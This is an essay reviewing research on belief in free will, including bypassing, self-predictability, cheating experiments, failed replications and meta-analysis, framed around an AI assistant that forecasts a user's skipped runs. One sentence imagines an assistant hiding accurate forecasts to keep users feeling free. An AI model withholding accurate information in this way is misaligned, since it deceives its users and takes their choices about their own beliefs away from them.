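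Determinism doesn't imply bypassing. Even if earlier events determined that the runner would be tired and prefer the sofa, her preference still helps keep her at home. Anyone who infers from determinism that her wishes don't matter makes much the same mistake as the fatalist who sees no point in calling a doctor. Murray and Nahmias argue that this mistake explains many cases in which people seem to find determinism threatening.

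Nahmias and Thompson found some support for this in the scanner study. When the neuroscientists merely predicted what Jill would do, only 21% of participants agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did. The more strongly participants agreed with statements like this, the more they tended to deny free will and responsibility (a correlation of 0.59). When the neuroscientists altered her vote, 59% said her reasons had no effect.

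The wording of a story also affects how people interpret it. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a Universe A, where everything is determined, and a Universe B, where everything except human decisions is determined. Most people who read about Universe A in the abstract took it to involve bypassing. Nahmias and Thompson blame the contrast between the universes. Told that decisions in B "do not have to happen the way they do", readers may infer that decisions in A would happen whatever anyone wanted.

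In a 2007 experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, every story was deterministic, but in some, people's actions were caused by thoughts, desires and plans, and in others by chemical reactions and neural processes. Participants were more likely to think people had free will and were responsible when their actions came from thoughts and desires. Nahmias and Thompson explain this by causal competition: people hesitate to hold someone responsible when they think causes other than her reasons fully explain what she did. If the same holds for AI forecasts, it would explain why a forecast based on the runner's typing speed might unsettle her more than one based on a late meeting.

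Knobe argues that people who infer bypassing picture the self as something outside the ordinary chain of causes, and are not simply confused. If earlier events cause everything that happens, then a self of that kind and its reasons have no effect on what people do. On this account, people infer bypassing because they already think that determinism and free will conflict. Nahmias and Thompson reply that most people have no such detailed theory of the self. They call people "theory-lite", meaning that people are sure they make choices but have few firm views about what underlies those choices.

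The correlation of 0.59 doesn't show why some participants denied that Jill had free will. Some may have done so because they thought her reasons had no effect. Others may have decided first that she wasn't free, and then agreed with the statement about her reasons because it seemed to fit. The statement is also ambiguous, since someone could agree with it and mean only that Jill's reasons couldn't change a result that was already settled.

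Bypassing is the most damaging conclusion the runner could draw from a forecast, whichever account of why people draw it is right. If she believes she will skip the run no matter what she wants, she has a reason to feel unfree and a reason to stop trying.

### Forecasts about oneself

People may judge their own case differently from Jill's. In 2010 the psychologists Pronin and Kugler reported that students rated their own decisions and life events as less predictable than those of people close to them, and concluded that people think they have more free will than others do. In the Inside Science article *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will*, Pronin suggested that both tendencies may be useful, because believing in their own free will supports people's belief that they can control what happens, and seeing others as predictable helps them prepare for what others will do.

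*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications of Pronin and Kugler's first experiment. Some participants rated their own lives and others rated the life of someone close to them. They rated, from 1 to 7, how predictable three past events and three future ones were. The future events were the person's career, whom they would marry and where they would live.

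The difference in the three replications was in the same direction as in Pronin and Kugler's results but much smaller. The combined effect was d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52), compared with 1.08 in the original. In the largest study, the average rating for future events was 2.9 for oneself and 3.4 for someone else. The difference for past events was smaller and not statistically significant.

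In another part of that study, 434 people rated both themselves and someone else, and the difference disappeared (d = 0.00). Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people who make both judgements together notice the inconsistency and correct it. This counts against the idea that people are strongly attached to being less predictable than everyone else.

It is also unclear how closely these ratings relate to free will. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the usual questionnaires on belief in free will don't directly mention unpredictability. Genschow and colleagues found that anti-free-will manipulations lowered belief in free will without detectably changing belief in unpredictability.

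An accurate forecast might therefore surprise people slightly more when it concerns themselves, but these studies measured expected predictability, not surprise. In the largest study, average predictability ratings for future events were below the midpoint of 4 for both oneself and others, so a correct forecast of a career or a marriage might surprise people whether it concerned themselves or someone else. A forecast of a habit would probably surprise them less. The runner already knows that she skips most Tuesdays, and may not think of skipping as an especially free choice to begin with. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a study by Fillon and colleagues in which people saw more free will in exceptional behaviour than in routine behaviour.

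No well-known study replaces the scanner with an AI system and asks participants whether being predicted makes them less free. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) comes closest. It reports an experiment in which people believed that an AI system had predicted their own choice. They could take one box or two, and the supposed prediction had already determined what one of the boxes contained. Many gave up a guaranteed dollar, apparently because they reasoned as if the AI already knew what they would do.

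In exploratory analyses, participants' beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with their choices. Firm believers in free will were apparently about as likely as others to treat their choice as something an AI could foresee. Naito and Shirado suggest that predictions may also affect the experience of agency, but the results they report concern choices and beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Someone could give up the dollar because she thinks the AI can predict her accurately, and still feel that the decision was entirely hers.

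## The experiments that linked disbelief in free will to cheating, effort and blame

If a series of correct forecasts does lead the runner to doubt her free will, the last step of the worry is that she will then try less, behave worse or disown responsibility for what she does. The evidence for this step comes mainly from experiments that gave people arguments against free will and recorded what they did next. Many of the results later failed to replicate. These include the best-known result, on cheating, which Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to reproduce in five studies in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). The designs of the original experiments also limit what even a successful replication could show about forecasts.

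### Two experiments on cheating

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reported two experiments on students. In the first, 30 undergraduates read one of two passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a 1994 book by the Nobel laureate Francis Crick. One group read Crick's claims that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now recognise this. The other read a passage on consciousness that didn't mention free will. Everyone then filled in questionnaires about free will and mood.

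The students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. They were told that a programming fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. They were also told that the experimenter wouldn't know whether they had pressed it, but that they should solve the problems honestly. In fact the computer counted the presses, and Vohs and Schooler treated every problem without a press as cheating.

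Students who had read Crick's attack on free will let the answer appear on an average of 14.0 of the 20 problems, compared with 9.7 in the other group. They also scored lower on belief in free will (13.6 against 16.8). This gap of 1.2 standard deviations is about four times the average effect that Genschow and colleagues later found. Either the passage worked unusually well on these students or the small sample exaggerated its effect.

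The evidence for a difference in cheating is also weaker than Vohs and Schooler reported. They give a t-value (the difference divided by its margin of uncertainty) of 3.04, but the value calculated from their printed averages and standard deviations is about 2.4 for two groups of 15. This raises the p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the passage had no effect, from about 0.005 to about 0.02.

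A more serious problem is that doing nothing counted as cheating. Vohs and Schooler acknowledge that the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest. A bored student who left the keyboard alone would have been counted as cheating on all 20 problems.

Their second experiment therefore used a task in which people had to do something to cheat. It involved 122 undergraduates, three of whom the researchers excluded. Some students thought about 15 statements for a minute each. In the determinism group, one statement described people as biological computers designed by evolution and programmed by the environment. The free-will group's statements were about resisting temptation and overriding one's genes, and a neutral group read facts about subjects such as sugar cane.

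The students then worked on 15 problems from practice tests for American graduate schools, earning $1 for each correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting and told them to mark their own work, take their pay from an envelope of coins and shred their answer sheets. In two other groups, the experimenter marked the answers and paid the students, which showed how many problems students actually solved. One of these groups had read the determinism statements first, so the researchers could check whether the statements improved performance.

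Students who had read the determinism statements and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups, which did not differ detectably from one another. The free-will statements raised belief in free will above the neutral group's level (23.1 against 20.0) but had no detectable effect on payments.

Because the students shredded their answers, the researchers knew only how much each session of two to five people had taken in total. Vohs and Schooler point out that one or two heavy cheats per session could have produced the difference. The shared envelope also affects the statistics, because a session's average payment is a single observation, however many people took part. The published analysis counted all 119 students separately and found a clear difference among the five groups (p < 0.01). A corrected manuscript by Vohs and Schooler on a University of Minnesota website has only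 72 observations, which is consistent with counting each self-paid session once. In that version, the overall difference is not quite significant (p = 0.068), but the planned comparison between the determinism group and the other four still is (p = 0.01).

Vohs and Schooler also claimed that the loss of belief in free will caused the extra cheating, based on a mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause could affect an outcome by changing a third variable. In the first experiment, students who believed less in free will cheated more (a correlation of −0.53). When the researchers included both the passage and the belief score in one statistical model, the belief score still predicted cheating but the passage no longer did.

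That pattern could arise if the passage weakened belief in free will and weaker belief led to cheating. But it could also arise if the passage made some students cynical or uninterested, which both lowered their questionnaire scores and made them careless about pressing the space bar. Randomly assigning the passages doesn't rule this out, because students' doubts about free will weren't randomly assigned. In the second experiment, the correlation of −0.47 is between each student's belief and the average payment in her session, so it can't show that the students who doubted free will were the ones who took the money.

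### Helping, conformity and effort

Other researchers soon used the same passage and statements to study different behaviour. In *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall (2009) found in one experiment that people who had read determinist statements were less willing to help others in imagined situations. In a second experiment, people who had read such statements served more hot sauce to someone who disliked spicy food, which the researchers used as a measure of aggression. A correlational study in the same paper found that people who already believed less in free will were less helpful.

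Alquist, Ainsworth and Baumeister (2013), in *Determined to conform*, likewise combined a correlational study with two experiments. People who believed less in free will described themselves as more likely to conform. In both experiments, the researchers weakened some participants' belief in free will. These participants stayed closer to the supposed opinions of other participants when judging paintings in the first experiment, and stuck more closely to examples the experimenter had provided in the second.

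Seto (2026) explains in *Belief in Free Will* that the second experiment also had a control group who saw bleak statements about the meaning of life, including one that compared the world to a colony of ants. This group conformed less than the people who had read material against free will, so low spirits alone don't seem to explain the result. If disbelief in free will does make people more compliant, a user who had come to doubt her freedom might also go along more readily with the assistant's next forecast.

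For *Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation*, Rigoni, Kuhn and colleagues (2011) had some participants read Crick's attack on free will, then recorded the readiness potential, an electrical wave in the brain that builds up before a voluntary movement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Belief in Free Will Lead to Action?* explains that this wave begins before people are aware of intending to move. The wave was weaker in participants who had read Crick's attack.

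The researchers suggested that people led to doubt free will put less intention into their movements. But they conceded, according to the British Psychological Society, that it is still unclear how disbelief affects effort. A smaller brain wave before a simple movement is at best indirect evidence about whether someone will give up on a demanding plan such as an evening run.

The study closest to everyday effort is correlational. In *Personal Philosophy and Personnel Achievement* (2010), Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues first asked 143 students how well they expected to do at work. Belief in free will correlated with these expectations at 0.33, and it still helped predict them after the researchers controlled for personality, locus of control and test scores.

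They then recruited 65 workers at a day-labour agency and asked a supervisor to rate each one on effort, reliability and three other qualities. Belief in free will correlated with the overall rating at 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in ratings. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.51, so the true correlation could be negligible or strong.

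Stillman and colleagues attribute the better ratings to the belief, but their data would look the same if success at work led people to believe they control their lives. Exhaustion might also lower both belief in free will and performance at work. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, describe a study of 800 people in which some had to write a story without the letters "a" and "n". Afterwards these people agreed less with the statement "I have free will" than people who had written without this restriction.

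The questionnaire is also a problem. One item, "People can overcome any obstacles if they truly want to", is closer to confidence in willpower than to a view about whether people could have chosen otherwise. Someone who agrees with it may work harder because she expects to succeed, in which case the result would partly reflect self-efficacy.

### Blame and punishment

Most research on responsibility has been about how people judge others. In 2014 the psychologist Azim Shariff and his colleagues reported four studies of punishment. In the first, which was correlational, people who believed less in free will were less in favour of retribution (punishing offenders because they deserve it) but no less in favour of punishment that prevents further crime.

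In the second study, participants read either Crick's attack on free will or a neutral passage, then recommended a prison sentence for a man who had killed someone. Those who read Crick recommended about five years on average, roughly half as long as the others. In the remaining two studies, people also became less retributive after reading about the brain processes behind behaviour or taking a university course in neuroscience. The course result is weaker evidence than the reading result, because students choose their own courses.

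In 2017 Oliver Genschow, Davide Rigoni and Marcel Brass reported six studies of the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. The runner's partner shows this bias if he blames her missed runs on laziness and overlooks her late meetings. In all six studies, people who believed more in free will showed more of the bias. In the two studies that were experiments, weakening the belief reduced the bias. In the last study, stronger believers in free will also gave larger punishments and rewards, and the bias statistically accounted for part of this link.

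Neither set of studies tested whether people disown responsibility for their own acts, as they would if the worry were right. After reading Crick, the runner might judge a colleague's missed deadline more kindly but still blame herself for staying on the sofa.

The findings on blame also make it less clear that disbelief in free will is harmful. Vohs and Schooler mention that determinism might encourage compassion for mentally ill people and discourage retribution, but conclude that if determinist messages make unethical behaviour more likely, "insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". In-Mind's *Free Will in Social Psychology*, an article from the laboratory that ran the aggression studies, adds that even people who reject free will can see from such results why society supports the belief.

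The philosopher Saul Smilansky holds that free will is an illusion that people need. In *‘Irresponsible and a Disservice’*, Miles (2013) attacks this position, which he calls illusionism. The title comes from the psychologist John Bargh, who objected to colleagues wanting to keep doubts about free will from the public.

Miles argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, because nobody chose the genes and experiences that made them who they are. Randomness in the brain would not make them responsible, since a random event isn't a choice either. If this is right, people who suffer for their bad choices are suffering for bad luck, and hiding this protects those who were luckier. Miles cites research by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, in which between 69% and 83% of Britons thought that virtually everyone who stayed poor in Britain did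 so by choice. He says this belief left them almost indifferent to poor people.

Compatibilists would reject the first part of this argument, because they don't think free choice requires people to have created themselves. The survey result, as Miles describes it, concerns beliefs about poverty, so it doesn't show that belief in free will causes the indifference. But he is right that an account of the harms of disbelief is incomplete if it includes cheating but leaves out cruelty. The same message could make people slightly less honest and much less vindictive. An assistant that hid accurate forecasts to keep its users feeling free would be applying Smilansky's policy on a small scale.

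### Why disbelief might change behaviour

Vohs and Schooler ended their article with three guesses about why their students cheated, and these guesses lead to different predictions. Doubting free will might give people an excuse to do as they like, reduce their motivation to resist temptation, or weaken their sense of being the one who acts.

| What disbelief in free will does | What should follow | What would count against it |
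|---|---|---|
| Supplies an excuse | More cheating and selfishness when people are tempted | Equally poor results on hard tasks that offer no temptation to break a rule |
| Reduces effort at self-control | Worse results on anything that takes effort, whether or not morality is involved | Normal results on tiring tasks |
| Reduces felt responsibility | Less guilt about one's bad acts, less pride in one's good ones | People disowning only their bad acts |

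Schooler and colleagues set out to test the second explanation. They based this explanation on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. If reading arguments against free will has a similar effect, it should impair the same tasks that tiredness does.

The results were mixed. When 63 people tried not to think about a purple elephant, those who had read that free will is an illusion did no worse than those who had read in favour of it. In a study of 60 people, the group that had read against free will solved about as many arithmetic problems as the other group, but took longer. In the study of 800, reading against free will slightly reduced the number of anagrams people solved, but the difference was not clearly significant. Ego depletion itself has since become doubtful, because a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no effect.

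Schooler and colleagues treated evidence against the effort explanation as indirect support for the excuse explanation, but it could also support other explanations. A direct test would compare people who have something to excuse with people who don't.

If disbelief in free will mainly gives people an excuse, the five-step chain may be unnecessary. The runner can tell her partner, "the assistant said I wouldn't come," while believing in free will as firmly as ever and feeling fully in control.

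The third explanation is closest to the worry about agency, but the evidence for it conflicts. *Lost in the Crowd* (Moynihan, Igou and van Tilburg, 2018) cites earlier work by Baumeister and colleagues as showing that these manipulations don't seem to affect feelings of agency, feelings of accountability or locus of control. But in a study of 314 people, Schooler and colleagues found that Crick's passage lowered scores for self-control and internal locus of control. Both measures concern control over one's life in general, so a person could score lower on them and still feel fully in control of everyday actions such as tying her shoes.

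Moynihan and colleagues suggest a fourth explanation, that disbelief makes life seem meaningless and people conform to escape this feeling. In their experiment with 85 people, those who had read against free will reported a stronger sense of meaninglessness. However, the comparison group read a passage in favour of free will, which may have produced part of the difference. The researchers also asked people directly how meaningless the text had made them feel, which can produce a demand effect, where answers change because participants guess what the experimenter expects. In Alquist's study, participants who read about the ant colony conformed less than those who read against free will, although both texts were bleak.

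### How these texts differ from a forecast

Crick made a claim about every human being, while the noon message is about one act by one person. The runner can accept that she will probably skip tonight's run without accepting Crick's claim, and she can agree with Crick but still think her assistant is useless.

Schooler and colleagues point out that the experimental texts also combine predictability with determinism, the reduction of the mind to the brain and hints of fatalism, so a change in belief after reading them can't be traced to any one of these ideas. When the researchers tried narrower messages, they found it harder to shift belief in free will. They wrote two news articles about the same brain-scanning research, one under the headline that free will is an illusion and the other under the headline that scientists had found out how it works. In most of their later studies, which article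 people read made no significant difference to their belief in free will.

A more forceful text lowered belief in free will further. Schooler and colleagues asked 223 people to rate their agreement with "I have free will" on a 100-point scale. The average was 84 after the favourable article, 74 after the unfavourable one and 63 after an essay by the biologist Jerry Coyne telling readers they had no real choice about keeping their New Year's resolutions. Even the milder unfavourable article stated outright that free will is an illusion. A forecast that someone will skip a run doesn't mention free will, so the runner would have to conclude for herself that it is an illusion.

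People may also resist a message when they can see what it is meant to influence. In a study of 414 people, Schooler and colleagues presented Crick's passage and the later questionnaires either as one study or as two unrelated ones. On several measures, including belief in free will, the passage had an effect only when the two parts seemed unrelated. They suggest that an obvious connection provokes reactance. By this reasoning, the noon message should provoke more resistance than the passage did, because it names the act it might influence.

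But a forecast is more personal than Crick's passage, so it could have a stronger effect. Seto worried that abstract statements might not engage people, so developed a task about their own lives. Participants choose three of ten statements about free will and describe how each has been true, or false, in their own experience. In studies by Seto and Hicks, those who described how the statements were false reported weaker belief in free will. They also felt more alienated from themselves and less authentic when making moral decisions.

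This is closer to the runner's situation, since a list of her skipped Tuesdays is also evidence from her own life. But Seto's participants were looking for examples of having little freedom, and nobody had predicted what they would do. The study compared them with people who wrote about having a lot of freedom, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from lowering one group's belief rather than raising the other's.

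An assistant could also make forecasts every day for years, whereas the statements in Vohs and Schooler's second experiment took 15 minutes. The neuroscience course was the longest exposure in any of these studies, but it taught students about brains in general and didn't give them weekly predictions of their own behaviour.

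## The failed replications and what remains of the findings

A replication supports the original cheating claim only if the material against free will lowers belief in free will and cheating rises. If belief falls but cheating stays the same, that counts against the claim. In most of the replications, however, belief hardly changed, and without a fall in belief we can learn little from an unchanged level of cheating about what disbelief would do.

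### Attempts to reproduce the cheating result

In 2013 the psychologist Rolf Zwaan repeated the first experiment by Vohs and Schooler online, with about 150 Americans instead of 30 students. Reading Crick's attack on free will had no detectable effect on belief or cheating. People who read it scored 25.9 on belief in free will, compared with 25.1 for the others, and let the answer appear on 4.5 of the 20 problems, compared with 6.0. Both small differences were in the opposite direction to the original result. The correlation between weaker belief and more cheating was 0.03, compared with 0.53 in the original.

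About half of Zwaan's participants didn't believe the story about the programming fault, but the passage had no detectable effect on those who did believe it either. Reading times were normal, so most people had apparently read the text. Zwaan also learned from Vohs that the original students were at the University of Utah and that about half were active in the Mormon Church, which the article hadn't mentioned. Free will matters in Mormon teaching, and he couldn't rule out that this made the students react differently.

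He then ran the experiment again in a laboratory with 60 people. This time those who had read Crick cheated slightly more (3.8 problems against 2.9), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (d = 0.23, p = 0.38). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from these figures, runs from about −0.28 to 0.74. The laboratory result is therefore consistent with a sizeable effect, though not with one as large as the original 0.88.

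The Reproducibility Project, published in 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies, including this experiment. Why Evolution Is True's *Another failure to replicate a much-cited study on free will and cheating* (2015) reports that it was the most cited of the 100. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla carried out the replication and found no significant effect on cheating. The New York Times reported that the difference was in the original direction but far weaker, perhaps because participants engaged less with the text. Belief in free will did not change detectably either, so the replication couldn't test whether disbelief leads to cheating.

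Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) reported four studies of threats to free will. According to a 2022 review by Genschow and colleagues, the threats weakened participants' belief in free will but did not affect moral behaviour, blame or punishment. One of the studies measured cheating. Participants' moral judgements were influenced by whether they thought the particular person they were judging had a choice. This matters for forecasts because they are also about a particular person.

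A common objection to failed replications is that the researchers ran the study badly. The *Many Labs 5* project (2020) addressed this by revising the procedures of ten studies from the Reproducibility Project whose designs the original authors had questioned before data collection. Experts reviewed the revised procedures before the researchers collected new data. For the free-will study, Buttrick and colleagues randomly assigned 621 people to a close repeat of Embley's version or a revised one. The revised version had an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire, since a difficult passage and a poor measure might have explained the earlier failure.

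The revisions made no difference to the outcome. With both versions combined, the effect was d = 0.064 for belief in free will (95% confidence interval −0.087 to 0.22) and d = 0.076 for cheating (−0.082 to 0.22). Participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat. This last result doesn't depend on the text, so it is useful even though the text did not change belief.

The largest replication attempt is *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), which reports five online studies, four of them preregistered. In three of these, participants did 15 problems on paper, were shown the answers and then reported how many they got right. Nobody could check an individual's report, but a higher average in one group would suggest more cheating. In the table, a negative d means the material against free will lowered belief in it.

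| Study | People | Material against free will | Change in belief in free will (d) | Problems reported correct: after this material / comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 15 statements, 30 seconds each | 0.23, not significant | Not measured |
| 2 | 283 | Crick's passage | −0.01, not significant | 9.52 / 10.34 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick's passage, with the problems before the belief questionnaire | −0.17, not significant | 9.78 / 10.08 |
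| 4 | 804 | 15 statements, 60 seconds each | −0.13 | Not measured |
| 5 | 982 | 15 statements | −0.15 | 9.88 / 10.11 |

Study 3 changed the order of the tasks because the questionnaire might have weakened the passage's effect before people had a chance to cheat. The new order made no detectable difference. In all three studies with a cheating task, people who had read the passage against free will reported slightly fewer correct answers than the others, but none of the differences was significant.

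Study 5 is the most informative because belief in free will fell and cheating didn't rise. Judging from its averages and standard deviations, the data are compatible with at most about 0.2 extra problems claimed per person. But participants had little incentive to cheat. Nadelhoffer and colleagues offered $10 bonuses to ten top scorers among roughly a thousand people, an average of about ten cents per participant, whereas Vohs and Schooler's second experiment paid a dollar for every correct answer. If disbelief in free will mainly gives people an excuse to cheat, it may have little effect when they have almost nothing to gain.

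Nadelhoffer and colleagues also asked participants in Studies 4 and 5 to rate the statement "I have free will" from 0 to 100. These ratings fell more than the questionnaire scores did. In Study 4 they averaged 73 after the statements against free will and 83 in the comparison group (d = 0.43). Perhaps people doubt their own freedom more readily than other people's. But participants could also easily guess which answer the researchers expected, because they had just spent up to 15 minutes reading statements such as "Science has demonstrated that free will is an illusion".

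### Pooling 145 experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 2022, Genschow and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, that tried to change belief in free will. They first tested whether the manipulations changed beliefs, and then whether they had downstream effects.

The manipulations lowered belief in free will by 0.29, raised belief in determinism by 0.17, and weakened dualism, the belief that mind and body are separate. The estimated effect on belief in unpredictability, the belief closest to what a forecast challenges, was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.07. Because the manipulations changed several beliefs at once, even a reliable effect on cheating would have been hard to attribute to weaker belief in free will in particular.

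The changes were larger when participants had to work with the material. A text alone lowered belief in free will by 0.18, while a text combined with statements lowered it by 0.79. Part of that gap exists because the combined version always had a comparison group that received messages in favour of free will. The effect was 0.38 when researchers measured belief right after the manipulation and 0.21 when participants did another task first, which suggests the effect fades within a single session.

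To measure downstream effects, Genschow and colleagues pooled 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour, including cheating, prejudice and refusing to help. On average, the manipulations increased it by g = 0.33 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.55). This average is weaker support for the worry than it appears, because effects tended to be large in small experiments and almost absent in large ones, the pattern that small-study bias produces.

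To correct for the bias, the researchers fitted a line through the results:

reported effect = corrected effect + slope × standard error

The standard error measures a study's imprecision and shrinks as the number of participants grows. The corrected effect is the value of the fitted line at a standard error of zero, which is the result expected from an infinitely large study. In a related test, the slope for antisocial behaviour was about 3. An experiment with 25 people per group has a standard error of about 0.28, and one with 500 per group has a standard error of about 0.06. With that slope, the smaller experiment would find an effect about 0.66 standard deviations larger, even if both tested the same thing.

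The corrected effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.00, and a second version of the method, which uses the square of the standard error, gave the same result. When the line ended below zero, Genschow and colleagues recorded the corrected effect as zero, because a reversed effect would probably be an overcorrection. The zeros are therefore not precise estimates of the true effect, but they do mean that the pooled studies provide no sound evidence of an increase.

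The method also doesn't show why small studies find larger effects. Researchers may have left small studies with null results unpublished. But a small laboratory study might also have an experimenter who holds people's attention better than a web page does. The correction would then remove part of a real effect. The method is even less reliable when there are few studies or when they differ greatly.

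This matters most for the separate behaviours, where the number of experiments is small:

| Outcome | Experiments | Effect before correction (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The interval for cheating includes a small reduction and an increase as large as the one Vohs and Schooler first reported. The correction reduced all three effects to zero, but Genschow and colleagues warn that there were too few experiments to trust it. For cheating, the large replications are better evidence because they found almost no effect without any correction.

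Two other comparisons count against a strong effect on antisocial behaviour. The average effect was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, and the latter was not significantly different from zero. Experiments that passed a manipulation check, and so clearly changed belief, had an average effect of 0.30, compared with 0.37 for those that failed one or didn't include one. If disbelief in free will caused the behaviour, the experiments that passed should have found larger effects.

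The researchers also used a method called p-curve to examine significant results across various outcomes. Significant p-values should bunch near zero if an effect is real and spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if it isn't. Across 49 experiments, the distribution was almost flat. It passed the formal test for containing some real effect, but removing the single most significant result made it fail. The test also didn't establish that there was no effect.

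### How small an effect could go unnoticed

A failed replication rules out effects above a certain size, and the chain from a text to behaviour gives reason to expect a small one. Suppose that an anti-free-will manipulation lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis. Suppose also that each standard deviation of belief changes behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations. The second figure is an assumption, chosen to represent a modest link. The expected effect on behaviour is then:

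0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual significance threshold, a study comparing two groups needs roughly this many people in each:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.058 would take about 4,700 people per group, or 9,400 in total. None of the replications above had a sample near that size. Study 5 by Nadelhoffer and colleagues had 491 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.18. If the comparison group reads neutral material, the expected fall in belief in free will is only 0.18, and a study would need about 12,000 people per group.

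The replications are therefore good evidence against the original claim but only weak evidence against a much smaller effect. By the same formula, detecting an effect of 0.88, the size found in Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, takes only about 20 people per group. A study with hundreds of people would almost certainly have found an effect that large if the manipulation had worked as it did in that experiment.

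Study 5 also allows a rough test of the link between belief and cheating. In the original experiment, belief fell by 1.20 standard deviations and cheating rose by 0.88, or 0.73 for each standard deviation that belief fell. At that rate, the fall of 0.15 in Study 5 should have raised reported scores by about 0.11. The confidence interval for the change in scores, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −0.19 to 0.06, so an increase of that size is unlikely. The test is rough because the fall in belief is itself uncertain and reported scores reflect ability as well as cheating.

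An effect of 0.058 would be barely noticeable in one person's life. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the text against free will would cheat more about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. An effect this small could still matter across millions of users. A few people could also react strongly without changing the average much, and none of these studies was large enough to find them reliably.

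A small effect could add up or wear off with repeated forecasts, and experiments with a single short exposure can't show which. A study published in January 2026 provides the best evidence on whether even one exposure has a lasting effect.

### Whether the change in belief lasts

Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, followed participants beyond the first session. Their article is a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results before the researchers knew them. This removes one cause of small-study bias, because a null result can't prevent publication.

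In the first two experiments, people who had read a short text against free will still reported weaker belief in it the next day. In the second experiment, there was also a difference after a week. By themselves, these results would suggest that a few minutes of reading can change people's views for days.

But participants who are asked about free will a day after reading that it doesn't exist may remember the text and guess what the researchers want to know. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the earlier session, and the text had no detectable effect on belief over time.

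The simplest explanation is that the lasting difference in the first two experiments was largely a demand effect. Recognising the study may instead have reminded people of arguments they had found convincing but had since stopped thinking about. Either way, the text did not seem to give them a new view that they carried into other situations.

The meta-analysis's 0.29 effect on belief may also be too high. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) points out that even a successful manipulation check may reflect what participants think the researchers expect. Most checks ask people whether they believe in free will soon after giving them a text that says it doesn't exist. If part of the 0.29 is a demand effect, the true change in belief is smaller, and any effect on behaviour that works through belief would be smaller too.

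Some people who guess a study's purpose may also resist it. Schooler and colleagues suspected this when Crick's passage had an effect only if it seemed unrelated to the questionnaire. A researcher who asks users right after a forecast whether they feel less free would struggle to tell a real change from either reaction.

### Conformity, blame and forgiveness

The evidence that disbelief in free will makes people more compliant has also weakened. In a thesis at Appalachian State University, Rebecca Smith repeated the first of Alquist and colleagues' two experiments. She tested 129 people and found no effect on conformity. The thesis went online in August 2025, although the replication catalogue FORRT dates it to 2019.

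Even if Smith divided these people into just two groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. That is enough to cast doubt on the published experiments on conformity, whose average effect in the meta-analysis was 0.90. A smaller effect remains possible, though the unpublished experiments averaged just 0.04.

One finding has held up better. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass reported in 2017 that weakening belief in free will made people less inclined to attribute others' behaviour to character. FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* records a successful replication by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024. The effect was small. Researchers who later used it to plan their own study gave it as d = 0.138, which means that someone who had read an argument against free will would show less of this tendency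 than someone from the comparison group about 54% of the time.

So changing belief in free will can have downstream effects. But this effect concerns how people explain what others do, and a slightly more charitable view of a colleague would be a minor harm at most.

It is also unclear whether such judgements carry over into decisions. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy* cites a study by Genschow and colleagues in which texts arguing against free will weakened professional judges' belief in it but didn't make their sentences more lenient. The judges' training and legal rules may have limited how much their general views about freedom affected their sentencing.

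*Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (Rationale Magazine, 2026), written by one of the researchers involved, provides more direct evidence on whether people disown responsibility for their own acts. In the first of two experiments, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone. Those who read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read material in favour of it, but they still agreed that they were responsible and at fault.

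In the second experiment, 262 people wrote about a time someone had hurt them. After reading a text against free will, participants were more forgiving and felt less hatred towards that person, but still held them responsible. The runner might similarly feel less ashamed of skipping a run without denying that she chose to skip it. That would help her if shame had been keeping her from starting again, but could make her run less if guilt usually motivated her.

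These results need replication as much as the earlier ones did. Forgiveness and responsibility were both self-reported, and participants may have guessed that arguments against free will were meant to make them more forgiving. The lack of a detectable change also doesn't rule out a small loss of felt responsibility, because an experiment with about 130 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 standard deviations or more.

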